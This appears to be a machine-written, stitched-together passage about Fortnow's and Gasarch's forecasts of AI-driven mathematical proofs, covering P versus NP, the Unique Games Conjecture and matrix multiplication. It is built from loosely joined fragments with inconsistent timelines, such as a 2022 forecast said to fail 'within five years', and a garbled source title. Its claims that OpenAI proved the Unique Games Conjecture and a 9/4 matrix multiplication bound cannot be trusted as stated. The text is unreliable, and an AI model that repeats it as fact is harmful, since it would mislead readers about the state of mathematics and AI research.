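Fortnow's record of predicting AI progress is mixed. In 2022 he thought that a system able to fill in and verify the proofs in his papers was a long way off, and he admits he failed to imagine that systems would find the proofs themselves within five years. In early November he said he had given up predicting what AI would prove next, except for P versus NP. He bases that forecast on the lack of any promising approach, so a new one would quickly undermine it.

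In 2026, OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-open conjecture about the difficulty of finding approximate solutions. In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Gasarch recalls that in 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, and in 2016 he expected one by 2026. In January 2026 he thought it would take another 10 to 20 years. His errors went in both directions, so they do not show that P versus NP will also be resolved earlier than expected.

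He had a similar experience with matrix multiplication. In late October he would have seen a few weeks without a better algorithm as a sign that 9/4 might be optimal, but he had not considered that a proof might come. OpenAI's proof came 30 days after his post on the subject. He replied to those who expect the Boolean version to take a long time, "Just wait 35 days", which would be 3 January 2027.
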